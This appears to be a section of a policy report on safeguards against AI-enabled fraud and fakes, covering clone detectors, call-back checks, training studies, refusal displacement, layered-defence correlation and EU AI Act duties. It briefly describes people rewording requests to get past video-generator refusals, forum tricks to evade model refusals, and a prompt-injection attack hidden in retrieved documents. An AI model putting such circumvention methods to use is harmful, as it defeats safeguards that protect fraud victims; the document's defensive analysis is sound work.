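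Marks can also interfere with detectors. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) reports that a commercial voice detector wrongly flagged 4% of genuine recordings. After the researchers added a watermark that some speech generators use, it flagged 13%. The detector had apparently learned to associate the watermark with fakes. The figures are rough because the test used 100 recordings per watermark, but they suggest that adding a watermark could be another way to discredit an authentic recording.

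### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of cloned calls and raises a false alarm on 5% of genuine ones. A firm could run it on every incoming call, of which one in 1,000 is cloned. Or it could run it only on certain requests, such as urgent payments to new accounts, of which one in ten is false. (To keep things simple, all the false requests use a cloned voice.)

| | Every call | Selected requests |
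|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Cloned | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 45 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.8% | 67% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fakes it detects and *f* its false-positive rate, then Jia and colleagues give the share of alarms that are right as

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

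Staff who hear 55 false alarms for every correct one will soon ignore them all. A better detector would still raise many false alarms. Ho and colleagues calculate that with a 1% false alarm rate and the same base rate of one in 1,000, 8.3% of alarms would be correct. Even at the 0.1% rate that Neural Defend reports, only about half would be correct, assuming the detector did as well on a telephone line.

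Paying whenever the detector raises no alarm is also risky. Of the 1,000 selected requests, 865 raise no alarm, and 10 of those are false. If each request is for $50,000, paying these 865 without another check costs the firm about $580 per request on average. A phone call to the manager takes a few minutes. Once the firm has selected the requests that deserve suspicion, it might as well call back about all of them, and the detector then adds very little.

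### Why training results conflict

Geissler and colleagues tried five short lessons on recognising AI-generated images. Before any training, people recognised 61.3% of the fakes. Written tips about typical errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised this to 68.8%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. The other three lessons (a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work) made no significant difference.

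The group that saw the example pictures recognised 80% of the real images, compared with 84% in the untrained group. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive, so a small increase in scepticism is quite possible. Two weeks later, none of the trained groups was significantly better at recognising fakes than the untrained one.

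Workplace training has done worse. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, reports a trial by Rozema and Davis with 12,511 employees, in which neither lectures nor interactive lessons significantly reduced clicks on phishing emails. The p-value of 0.450 alone would not rule out a benefit, but all the effect sizes were below 0.01, so any benefit was probably tiny. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The company sent fake phishing emails and gave training as part of the exercise. This combination did not make employees more resistant to phishing and may even have made them more likely to fall for it.

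The studies measured different things, so their results could both be right. Geissler and colleagues tested people right after the lesson, asking them whether each of 15 images was fake, and ten were. An employee gets an occasional phishing email among hundreds of honest ones while trying to finish something else, and nobody asks her to classify it, so she may have the skill to spot it but not be using it. Phishing emails also needn't contain anything as obvious as a merged finger. The lessons about images will presumably become less useful as generators stop making such errors.

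Whether training helps may also depend on the medium. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found a benefit for images. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Similar training may therefore not help the clerk in case A recognize a cloned voice.

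Training might work better if it taught people when to stop instead of what to look for. The review *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a university experiment in which some people learned additional rules for recognising phishing and others learned to pause and pay attention to what a message was requesting. Ten days later, 13.4% of the first group and 7.5% of the second responded to a simulated phishing email that asked for their passwords. This was a single study from 2017, and its result may not carry over to a busy accounts department.

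Lain and colleagues found that employees' judgement was more useful when the company let them report suspicious emails. The reports identified new phishing campaigns quickly, without creating an unmanageable amount of work. This helps in case C because one alert employee can protect hundreds of others. A click rate misses this benefit because it counts only the employees who weren't alert.

### Working case A through the checks

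Suppose the cloned voice asks the clerk to send $50,000 to a supplier's new bank account before the end of the day. The firm could have her do the following:

1. She writes down the amount, the account and the reason, says that she will ring back, and hangs up.
2. She rings the manager on the number in the staff directory. She doesn't press redial or use a number that the caller gave her. If the manager doesn't answer, the payment waits until she reaches the manager or somebody else with the authority to confirm it.
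3. She rings the supplier about the new account, using the number on an old contract.
4. A second employee looks at the invoice and the record of both calls, and approves the payment with a separate login.
5. The firm holds the first payment to any new account for a day and notifies the manager and the head of finance.

The fraud in case A fails at the second step, however good the clone is. The later steps guard against other frauds. If a criminal has taken over the manager's phone number, the clerk's call will reach the criminal, but the supplier can still say that its account hasn't changed. If the manager's request is genuine but based on a forged invoice, the clerk can discover the forgery by calling the supplier.

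A second approver is useful only if that person checks something. If the clerk says "the manager rang, it's fine" and the colleague clicks "approve", both of them have relied on the same phone call. The delay only gives the real manager time to read the notice and object. A fraudster can also split a large payment into small ones that fall below the limits, so the firm should apply its limits to the total it sends to an account.

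The firm then has to decide which requests to check this way. Ho and colleagues suggest three kinds of warning sign: a claim to authority that nobody has confirmed, a departure from normal procedure, and pressure. In their invented example, a supposed chief executive calls to request a secret transfer, wants to skip the approval form, and says there is no time to ask the finance director. Resistance to being checked is probably the most telling sign. But Ho and colleagues say nobody has yet tested how reliably such signs separate fraud from honest urgency. A patient fraudster can also be calm and polite. A fixed rule, such as calling back to confirm every new account and every payment above $10,000, works even when the clerk suspects nothing.

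Calling back costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. If a firm makes 200 such calls a month, each takes five minutes, and an hour of staff time costs $40, the calls cost $8,000 a year. The FBI's figures for business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI work out to an average loss of about $220,000 each, so preventing one such loss every 27 years would cover the cost of the calls. A few enormous losses probably raise that average, and the calculation omits the cost of late payments, but the calls would still be worthwhile even if the estimate were well off.

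### Arup and Ferrari

The finance worker at Arup who paid out HK$200 million in 2024 had suspected phishing. In effect he used a video call to check the request, but the fraudsters controlled the call, so the confirmations that seemed to come from several colleagues all came from one source. If he had hung up and called any one of those colleagues on a stored number, the fraudsters would have needed to control that person's phone as well. A second approver on the same video call might well have been fooled too, and so might a clerk trained to spot deepfakes.

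A quicker check is to ask the caller about something you should both know. Ho and colleagues report that this stopped a fraudster who was impersonating a Ferrari executive. It takes seconds and doesn't require hanging up, but it is weaker than ringing back if the fraudster has been reading the executive's email, which may contain the answer. In a 2026 case in Japan, an employer suspected a job applicant of using a deepfake and told them to attend in person, and the applicant withdrew. These few reported cases don't show how often such checks succeed, since firms have little reason to publicise failed frauds.

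Software could verify callers for recipients. *CallShield* (2026) proposes a system in which two people, or a customer and a bank, exchange a secret key in advance. During a call, their phones hide a short challenge and response in the sound, and the recipient's phone confirms that the caller's phone holds the key. Unlike a clone detector, this system doesn't have to keep up with better voice generators. But like the authentication of calling numbers, it identifies the phone and not the person, so a daughter who calls from a stranger's phone after an accident would fail the test just as an impostor would. It also can't help with calls from people who haven't set it up.

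### A password for the family

A family can agree on a password for emergencies. They should choose it face to face, keep it out of their messages, and pick something a stranger couldn't find on Instagram. Whoever receives an emergency call should ask for the password and never say it first, because a scammer may try to get it by saying "I'm too upset, just remind me".

Deborah Del Mastro's case shows the limits of this. The man who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter let the voice speak only briefly, so he could have refused to let it answer any question. A real victim might also forget the word. The family therefore needs a second check that doesn't require the caller's cooperation, such as texting the daughter, ringing her workplace or asking a neighbour to do either from another phone. Del Mastro's daughter was at work, so any of these would probably have exposed the fraud within minutes.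 Checking is hard while the caller is forbidding it, so it helps to agree beforehand that everyone in the family will check, whatever the caller threatens.

### Looking for an independent source

Somebody who sees the fabricated news video in case B has no one to call to verify it, but they can look for a source that got its information independently. Ten websites that embed the same clip count as one source. A second camera angle, a statement from the local fire service or a reporter at the scene would each be independent. A reverse image search can also reveal that the footage is three years old.

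If a video shows a large explosion in a capital city, finding no other footage or reports after about an hour is evidence against it, because many people would have filmed a real explosion. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence five minutes after the event, or in a village without reporters. Geissler and colleagues point out that such searches take time and effort, and people won't do them for every suspicious picture. Most viewers can instead hold off sharing the video until they know whether the explosion happened. But *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found that people who overestimated their ability to recognise AI videos were more inclined to share them.

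Viewers can also check for a mark, for instance with the SynthID detector in Google's Gemini app or OpenAI's public tool. If they find none, they should keep looking for another source.

Asking a chatbot whether a video looks real is different from checking it for a mark, even when the same app does both. The chatbot may be judging by how the pixels look, so the user needs to know whether it found a mark. Liang and colleagues asked several models whether videos looked real. GPT-5.5 called more than 99% of the real videos real but recognised fewer than 5% of the fakes, so its verdict of "real" was almost no evidence that a video was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, averaged 63% accuracy over real and fake videos. These models may do better on still pictures. Leading models beat young adults at recognising AI portraits, though they were worse at judging how sure to be. On the difficult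 images in *VendorBench-100* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms but missed many fakes. Newer models may have improved, but users have no easy way to find out how well the current one does.

A better question for a chatbot is "Who else has reported this explosion, and how do they know?" A chatbot with web search may find in seconds what would take a person ten minutes. The user should still open the reports, because the chatbot may count ten copies of one rumour as ten sources, and in the first minutes there may be nothing reliable to find.

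Some people already leave this judgement to AI agents that read their email. Litvak tested 11 models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, with ten different sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, let through under 1% of the phishing when its instructions put security first and 97% when they put efficiency first. The most effective instructions had models compare the sender's domain with the link's domain, but their success fell by up to half when the phisher registered one domain and used it for both. For case C, a firm should therefore test an agent with its actual instructions, but even then should not let it approve a change of bank details.

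### Who pays for all this checking

Checking mostly inconveniences honest people. An honest supplier gets paid a day late. A manager who really is stuck at an airport has to wait while the clerk makes calls, and may feel insulted. The firm can reduce the offence by applying the rule to everyone and having the managers announce it themselves. If a manager later scolds a clerk for ringing back, the clerk will probably stop doing it, even though the rule still requires it.

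Judging whether media look or sound fake also has drawbacks, and they are easier to overlook. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that Americans thought a genuine educational video less credible when a filter blurred it with a ghostly second image. Viewers may likewise doubt a witness's footage of an airstrike filmed on a cheap phone, especially if they have learned to treat glitches as a sign of AI. Even a perfect clone detector would flag every call from a person who speaks through a synthetic voice. Calling that person back on a stored number avoids this problem because it tests who is asking, not how they sound.

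Older people don't seem to be much worse than younger people at recognising cloned voices. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, though they compared only people between 18 and 49. Barrington and colleagues' listeners were up to 77, and age made no significant difference. But these were people who take part in online studies, and an 85-year-old with a hearing aid may well do worse. Still, lessons in recognising synthetic voices are probably not what most older people need.

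Some recipients may have nobody to ask. A second approver, a family password and a neighbour's phone all depend on another person, and scammers work hard to keep that person away. A widow who lives alone has to interrupt a frightening call, remember to verify it and find a number by herself. A sole trader has no colleague to approve a payment. For them, the bank may be the only other party who can step in before the money goes. It could hold a first payment to a new account by default, or let the customer name a relative whom it will ring about unusual withdrawals. Some customers will resent having to explain their spending to a bank clerk, so they should be able to turn such a service off. This should take effect only after a delay, because otherwise the scammer will tell them to do it during the call.

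## Combining the layers and counting the costs

Every safeguard lets some deceptions through, and most of them also trouble honest people. Anyone choosing between two safeguards, or deciding whether to pay for both, needs a rough idea of how many deceptions each would prevent. One way to get it is this:

1. Imagine 1,000 attempts at one kind of deception.
2. For each safeguard, estimate what share of the attempts it reaches and what share of those it stops.
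3. Allow for displacement, since some deceivers will switch to another tool or channel.
4. Change the estimates one at a time and see whether the ranking of the safeguards changes.

The last step matters most, because researchers have measured few of the inputs. The numbers below are illustrative unless a named study supplies them.

### How many attempts a refusal removes

A refusal prevents a deception only if the deceiver uses a hosted tool, the tool refuses, and the deceiver then gives up. Let *h* be the share of deceivers who use hosted tools, *r* the share of those whom the tools refuse, and *s* the share of refused users who switch to another tool and succeed. The share of attempts removed is

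*h* × *r* × (1 − *s*).

With *h* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.7, that is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144. An 80% refusal rate therefore removes only 14.4% of attempts. Perfect refusals would remove 18%. Lowering *s* from 0.7 to 0.5 would do more, raising the share to 24%. The result also depends heavily on who is deceiving:

| Deceiver | *h* | *r* | *s* | Attempts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 14.4% |
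| Schoolboys with free apps | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 57.6% |
| Fraud gangs with a technician | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.2% |

### Evidence for the three inputs

For text, a high *r* is plausible. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models for the UK's AI Security Institute. They split romance scams, impersonations of chief executives and identity theft into series of twelve requests, some openly criminal and some disguised, for instance as research for a security presentation. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of responses and produced ready-to-use material in 5.6%. Models with their safeguards removed produced such material in 22.5%. The 88.5% isn't quite *r*, because it includes unhelpful answers, and one good script from the twelve requests may be enough for a scammer.

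For false news videos, *r* = 0.8 is much too high. In NewsGuard's test, Sora at first refused 9 of 20 false claims, but only 4 after the testers reworded their requests. Deceivers can reword too, so *r* should be the share of people who never get what they want, rather than the share of requests refused. With *r* = 0.2, refusals would remove 3.6% of attempts.

The best evidence on *h* comes from an unusual group, the makers of sexual deepfakes posted on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) used detection software to identify the models behind these deepfakes and found that the open-weight model Wan had made 66.5% of the videos. That would put *h* at no more than about a third for video. But some of these people presumably chose Wan because a hosted tool had refused them. In the formula, *h* is the share who would use hosted tools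 if nobody refused them, which must be higher than the share who did use them.

Ordinary cybercriminals seem to prefer hosted tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions on cybercrime forums up to July 2026 and found that people mostly used mainstream products. From late 2024, forum users complained that tricks for getting past refusals were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, but these were slower and generally worse, so even users who switched successfully were at a disadvantage. Many users also thought the Chinese service DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than American ones, so a refused user may not need an open-weight model. The forums offered little direct evidence on voice or video fraud, which may be the work of more professional groups.

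Nobody seems to have measured *s* directly. Substitutes are available. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 25 uncensored language models with over a million downloads each, but downloads don't show how many people came from a service that had refused them.

The closest measurement of displacement concerns websites. In May 2025, the sexual-deepfake forum MrDeepfakes shut down, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined three other sites. They combined data from other pornographic sections of each site to forecast activity in its deepfake section without the two events. One site received 737 more deepfake posts a week than forecast, and 111 more newly active contributors. They found no overall decline on any of the three sites.

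This is good evidence that closing one site doesn't end the activity, but it isn't enough to estimate *s*. The researchers didn't follow individual MrDeepfakes users, and the rise on that site began in March, before either event. People who have lost a place to post also differ from people whose requests a tool has blocked. The rush to Grok when it began generating undressed images of people suggests that *s* is low for those who act on impulse.

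Tools can move between sites, just as people can. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reports that about 5,000 deepfake models reappeared on the hosting site Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models on one archive had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available to download.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the effect of these safeguards indirectly, by watching what people charge to make forbidden images. In 2023, one forum seller asked for a dollar a picture. If refusals and bans work, the price should rise.

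### A thousand attempts in cases A and B

In case A, 1,000 fraudsters plan to call a clerk with a clone of the manager's voice. Refusals stop 144 of them. If clerks call back on about 70% of the remaining requests, and a call-back exposes the fraud 95% of the time, call-backs stop 66.5% of those frauds.

Success is harder to count in case B, since one fabricated video can have millions of viewers. We assume that 1,000 such videos would have equally large audiences, and we count a video that loses 30% of its believers as 0.7 of a success. We also assume that platforms label 33% of the videos, roughly the share in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, and that a label cuts belief by 30%. Finally, we assume that corrections reach 5% of viewers and, generously, that they convince all of them.

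| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after refusals | 856 | 856 |
| Left after call-backs | 287 | – |
| Left after labels | – | 771 |
| Left after corrections | – | 733 |

The 95% figure for call-backs is a guess, since firms rarely publish such results, but judging by ear looks worse. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people's accuracy at detecting deepfakes was about 55.5%. If clerks listened carefully to every caller and caught 55.5% of the clones, 381 frauds would succeed, compared with 287 when they call back on only 70% of requests. Clerks judging by ear would also turn away many real managers.

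The value of a safeguard depends on what else is in place. Call-backs alone would leave 335 successful frauds in case A. Adding refusals lowers that to 287, so they prevent 48 frauds, not 144, because call-backs would have caught most of the others anyway. Stricter voice-cloning services therefore add little protection for a firm that already calls back, but much more for a grandmother who doesn't.

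### Which inputs change the ranking

In case A, call-backs prevent more frauds than refusals unless clerks make them for fewer than about 15% of requests. Even if no refused fraudster switched tools, refusals would prevent more only if clerks made call-backs for fewer than half of requests. Raising the refusal rate from 80% to 100% would also help less than raising the call-back rate from 70% to 90%. The first change would lower the number of successful frauds from 287 to 275, and the second would lower it to 124.

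Case B has no such clear winner. Taken separately, refusals prevent 144 successes, labels 99 and corrections 50. A modest change to any one of five inputs would put labels ahead of refusals:

| Input | Assumed | Labels overtake refusals if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Deceivers using hosted tools (*h*) | 60% | Below 41% |
| Refusal rate (*r*) | 80% | Below 55% |
| Refused users who switch (*s*) | 70% | Above 79% |
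| Fakes with a label | 33% | Above 48% |
| Fall in belief from a label | 30% | Above 44% |

NewsGuard's results put the refusal rate well below 55%. But labels may do less than the table assumes. The labels Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested reduced wrong answers about false claims with AI pictures by only 16%, although a specific warning cut a deepfake's influence by 45% in one of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments. Labels may also make people trust unlabelled fakes more. If belief in unlabelled fakes rises by a fifth as much as belief in labelled ones falls, labels prevent 59 successes instead of 99.

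These inputs are too uncertain to justify choosing between refusals and labels in case B by comparing the totals. It is more certain that all three measures together still leave most of the deception in place. A platform could probably do more by acting before the videos reach their audience. If it stopped recommending 40% of the videos early enough to halve their audiences, it would prevent 200 successes.

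Holding the number of attempts at 1,000 is a simplification, because fraudsters who earn less may give up or make more calls to compensate. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (Tijani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapted an epidemic model to scammers and victims and fitted it to Canadian fraud reports. In the model, the spread of scams depended overwhelmingly on how fast scammers joined, quit and were arrested, and much less on how susceptible victims were. This result comes from varying the model's parameters, and nobody has tested it with a real intervention, but it is a reason not to judge arrests and account closures only by the frauds they stop directly.

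### Why the mail filter does most in case C

A phisher can ask a model for an ordinary-looking email without mentioning the fraudulent web page, so suppose hosted models refuse only the 5% of phishers who reveal what they are doing. With the same *h* and *s* as before, refusals would remove 9 of 1,000 phishing emails. Even an implausible refusal rate of 80% would remove only 144.

Suppose 800 of the emails contain a link or an attachment, which the mail filter can detect, and 200 contain only a request. If the filter stops 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, it stops 760 + 60 = 820 emails.

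A safeguard can stop only what it inspects. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) illustrate this in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* with a simulated chatbot whose detection rates they made up. An attack hidden in a retrieved document succeeded 80% of the time against the model alone. Adding a filter on the user's messages lowered this only to 76%, because the attack hardly ever passed through the filter.

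In the example, 140 of the 180 emails that pass the mail filter have no link, although only a fifth of all the emails sent had none. The pattern seems similar for text messages in Britain. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) analysed 213,000 scam texts that phone users had reported, and found that most of those that got past the operators' filters contained no web address. The researchers suspect that the operators have become good at blocking links. They also noticed more texts asking the victim to ring a number, which moves the deception to a phone call, where no filter checks what is said.

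A firm with a good mail filter should therefore expect the phishing that gets through to look like a plain request from a colleague or supplier. The out-of-band check from case A is then useful in case C too, especially for changes to bank details.

### Why the layers fail together

The calculations for cases A and B multiplied the shares that get through each layer. This is correct only if a deceiver who gets past one layer is no more likely than anyone else to get past the next. Usually he is more likely to, because the same skill helps with both.

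Suppose half the deceivers are skilled and half are casual. Each of two layers stops 80% of the casual ones and 20% of the skilled ones, so each layer alone lets half of all deceivers through. Multiplying suggests that ½ × ½ = 25% will get past both. But the correct calculation treats the two groups separately:

- Casual: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get through.
- Skilled: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% get through.

On average, 34% of deceivers get past both layers, and nearly all of them are skilled. A third layer of the same kind would lower the figure to 26%, whereas multiplying the layers' average pass rates would predict 12.5%. If the second layer instead stopped half of the skilled deceivers and half of the unskilled ones, only 25% would get past the first two. Calling the manager back on a stored number is closer to this kind of layer, because skill at voice cloning doesn't help a fraudster intercept the call.

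A formula in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, expresses the same problem as a correlation. If shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ get past each layer separately, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' failures. In the example both shares are 0.5, so the formula becomes 0.25 + 0.25*ρ*, and 34% corresponds to *ρ* = 0.36. At *ρ* = 1 the second layer adds nothing. When they measured several safeguards for language models, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that most of the shared failure came from some cases being harder to stop than others, whatever the safeguard.

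With many layers, multiplying their failure rates can greatly understate the chance that all of them fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Safeguards designed by different people can still fail in the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that safeguards built on the same family of AI models can also share weaknesses, and that two filters may both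 fail to interpret a message in Telugu typed with Latin letters.

The evidence recipients rely on can also be correlated. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and can keep five people looking the same across images, so three matching pictures of an explosion may come from one person at one computer. Wu and colleagues note that agreement between images made from the same references is weak corroboration.

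The shared weakness that matters most when choosing between layers is probably the open-weight tool. A deceiver who uses one can avoid refusals, watermarks and the platform labels that depend on watermarks. In case B, refusals can therefore weaken labels. Suppose platforms label 55% of fakes from hosted tools and none from open-weight tools. If 60% of deceivers use hosted tools, the overall labelling rate is the 33% assumed earlier.

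If the hosted tools now refuse 480 of their 600 deceivers, 144 give up and 336 switch to open-weight tools. Only 120 of the remaining 856 videos come from hosted tools, so platforms label just 66, or under 8%. After labels and corrections, about 794 deceptions succeed instead of 733. The effect would be smaller in practice, because generators were already refusing some requests when Rijsbosch and colleagues took their sample.

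A refusal can even make matters worse. If a hosted tool makes the video, there is a 55% chance that it carries a label, which removes 30% of belief, so the expected deception is 1 − 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.835 of what an unlabelled video would achieve. If the tool refuses, the expected deception is *s*, the chance that the deceiver makes an unlabelled video elsewhere. On these numbers, refusing backfires if more than 83.5% of refused users switch to another tool that doesn't label the video. Propaganda units might switch that often, but most people making a fake for fun surely wouldn't. The argument doesn't apply to sexual images of real people, because a label does little to reduce their harm.

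### The cost of each deception prevented

Suppose a hosted service receives a million honest requests and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 20,000. If it also receives 1,000 attempts at deception and half of refused users switch, the formula gives 240 deceptions prevented, or 83 wrongful refusals for each one. If 70% switch, the service prevents 144 deceptions, with 139 wrongful refusals for each.

Extra filters stop more deceivers, but they also block more legitimate requests. In Darapaneni and colleagues' simulation, two filters together blocked 4.9% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the service would refuse 204 legitimate requests for each of the 240 deceptions.

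For call-backs, suppose a group of firms receives 10,000 payment requests, of which 10 are fraudulent. Clerks call back about 7,000 of them, including 7 of the fraudulent ones, and stop 7 × 0.95 = 6.65 frauds. At five minutes a call, that takes 583 hours, or about 88 hours for each fraud stopped. At $40 an hour, stopping one fraud costs about $3,500, which is good value if a typical fraud costs tens of thousands of dollars.

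The firms could reduce the time spent per fraud stopped much further by choosing which requests to check. If they could narrow the 10,000 requests to 100 that included all 10 frauds, and clerks called back about 70 of those, the calls would stop the same 6.65 frauds and take less than an hour per fraud. The table adds the mail filter from case C, assuming that it handles a million honest emails and wrongly quarantines one in 1,000.

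| Safeguard | Burden on honest people | Deceptions prevented | Burden for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20,000 refused requests | 240 | 83 refused requests |
| Call-backs on all kinds of payment | 7,000 calls | 6.65 | 88 hours |
| Call-backs on selected payments | 70 calls | 6.65 | 53 minutes |
| Mail filter | 1,000 quarantined emails | 820 | 1.2 quarantined emails |

Comparing these rows requires a common unit, and the result can depend on which unit is chosen. If a wrongful refusal wastes ten minutes, 83 of them waste 14 hours, which is much less than 88. But for someone with ALS who wants their old voice back, a refusal may do far more harm than wasting ten minutes. The deceptions also differ in harm. One fraud may cost a firm $200,000, while one phishing email may lead only to a stolen password that the firm resets the same afternoon.

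The burden also falls on different people depending on the safeguard. A firm that calls back pays for the calls and keeps the savings, so it can weigh one against the other. Honest users refused by a voice-cloning service get nothing in return, and the clerk its refusals protect may never have heard of the service.

The harm from labels is the hardest to measure because honest posters lose credibility rather than time. Suppose labelled honest posts outnumber labelled fakes by 20 to 1, and every post has the same number of viewers. If a label makes 10% of a fake's viewers stop believing it and 2% of an honest post's viewers doubt it, four people wrongly doubt an honest post for every one who stops believing a fake.

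### The four layers on the three yardsticks

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each layer, and they assume that somebody runs the safeguard competently.

| Layer | Burden on honest users | Ease of circumvention | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Low for most people, but high for satirists and others whose requests resemble abuse | Easy for anyone willing to use an open-weight tool; harder for people acting on impulse | Good for hosted models, which have logs and accounts; poor once people have downloaded a model |
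| Output | Little effort, but some loss of credibility and a risk to privacy if marks identify people | Easy: rewrite the text, or use a tool that adds no mark | Fair: a surviving mark can identify the tool, but finding the user takes the provider's records |
| Distribution | Moderate: mistaken labels, lost reach and quarantined mail | Moderate: open new accounts, leave out the link or move to a private channel | Good where platforms keep records and handle appeals; poor for phone calls and encrypted chats |
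| Recipient | A few minutes and some delay for most firms; much heavier for people with nobody to ask | Hard if the recipient calls a stored number; easy if the recipient judges by ear or eye | Good in firms that record their checks; poor in families, where the victim may simply get the blame |

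## Dividing responsibility among the parties

Knowing which safeguards prevent the most deception doesn't settle who should have to provide them, or who should pay when they fail. Suppose in case A the clerk sends $50,000 to the account that the cloned voice gave her, and the money is gone by evening. Apart from the fraudster, five parties were involved in the payment: the voice-cloning service, the telephone company, the clerk's employer, the employer's bank, and the bank where the fraudster had his account. Which of them should bear the loss depends on which of several principles is applied.

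### Five principles and one lost payment

Fault is the least controversial principle. The fraudster lied and took the money, so he should pay it back. But the police may never find out who he is, and if they do, he may already have spent the money. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay *judgment-proof*, because a victim who wins in court still gets nothing.

The least-cost avoider in case A is probably the employer, because a call-back takes only five minutes. The answer is different for other harms. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that AI companies can prevent sexual deepfakes more cheaply than users can. The argument is a good one, since a girl whose classmate uses an app to turn her photograph into a nude image has no precaution equivalent to a call-back.

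Another principle is that each party should answer for what it controls. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues quote FTC commissioners who wanted to hold the suppliers of such tools liable to "align responsibility with capability and control". In case A, the cloning service decides whose voice it will copy, the employer decides how clerks approve payments, and the fraudster's bank decides who may open an account. All three have duties under this principle, but it doesn't determine how to split the $50,000 among them.

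One could also make whoever profits from the tool pay for the harm it does. The cloning service may have earned only $5 from the fraudster, and taking that away would not compensate the employer or deter the service. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues therefore suggest that a court could take a larger sum from a negligent AI company, either the money it saved by leaving out safeguards or all its profits from the unsafe product.

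Finally, the loss could fall on whoever can compensate the victim, usually a bank or a large AI company, even if it did nothing wrong. This principle helps victims most, but it can weaken other people's precautions. Suppose a firm has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing $50,000 to a cloned voice, and call-backs costing $2,000 a year would prevent two-thirds of those losses. Calling back would save the firm about $3,300 a year in expected losses, which is more than it costs. If a bank refunded 90% of every loss, calling back would save the firm only about $330, and the firm would have a financial reason to stop. Similarly, a bank that never refunds losses has little financial reason to hold a suspicious payment.

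The principles conflict most when several parties were careless. Suppose the employer had no call-back rule and the cloning service had no consent check. Both are responsible under the control principle, but only the employer is under the least-cost principle, and ability to compensate may place responsibility on a bank that followed every rule. It seems best to assign duties by control and to make a party pay only if it failed in its own duty. Ability to compensate can then determine who pays first when the victim can't wait for the parties to resolve their dispute.

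### What EU law requires of providers and deployers

EU law mostly assigns responsibility to the party in control. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI output, and since 2 December this has applied to older systems too. Since August, Article 50(4) has required all the deployers it covers to tell people that a deepfake is AI-generated. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. People must be able to see or hear the notice without a special tool, no later than when they first encounter the deepfake.

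The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) illustrate who counts as a deployer with a company that orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI. The agency is the deployer, not its customer or its individual animators. A firm that both builds a generator and publishes deepfakes made with it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

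The rule for text is narrower. Deployers must label AI-generated text if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. The phishing email in case C falls outside this duty because nobody publishes it.

These duties are poorly suited to case A. The Commission treats someone who regularly earns money from an activity as a professional, so a career fraudster appears to be a deployer with a legal duty to disclose that the manager's voice he uses is fake. He won't comply, and if the police caught him, a fine for the missing label would matter far less than the penalties for fraud. A separate rule, Article 50(1), could help if an AI agent conducted the whole conversation. The agent's provider must design it so that people know they are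 talking to an AI, and according to the law firm Reed Smith, under the final guidelines agents should also disclose on whose behalf they act. A fraudster can avoid this rule by using a tool that reads out what he types.

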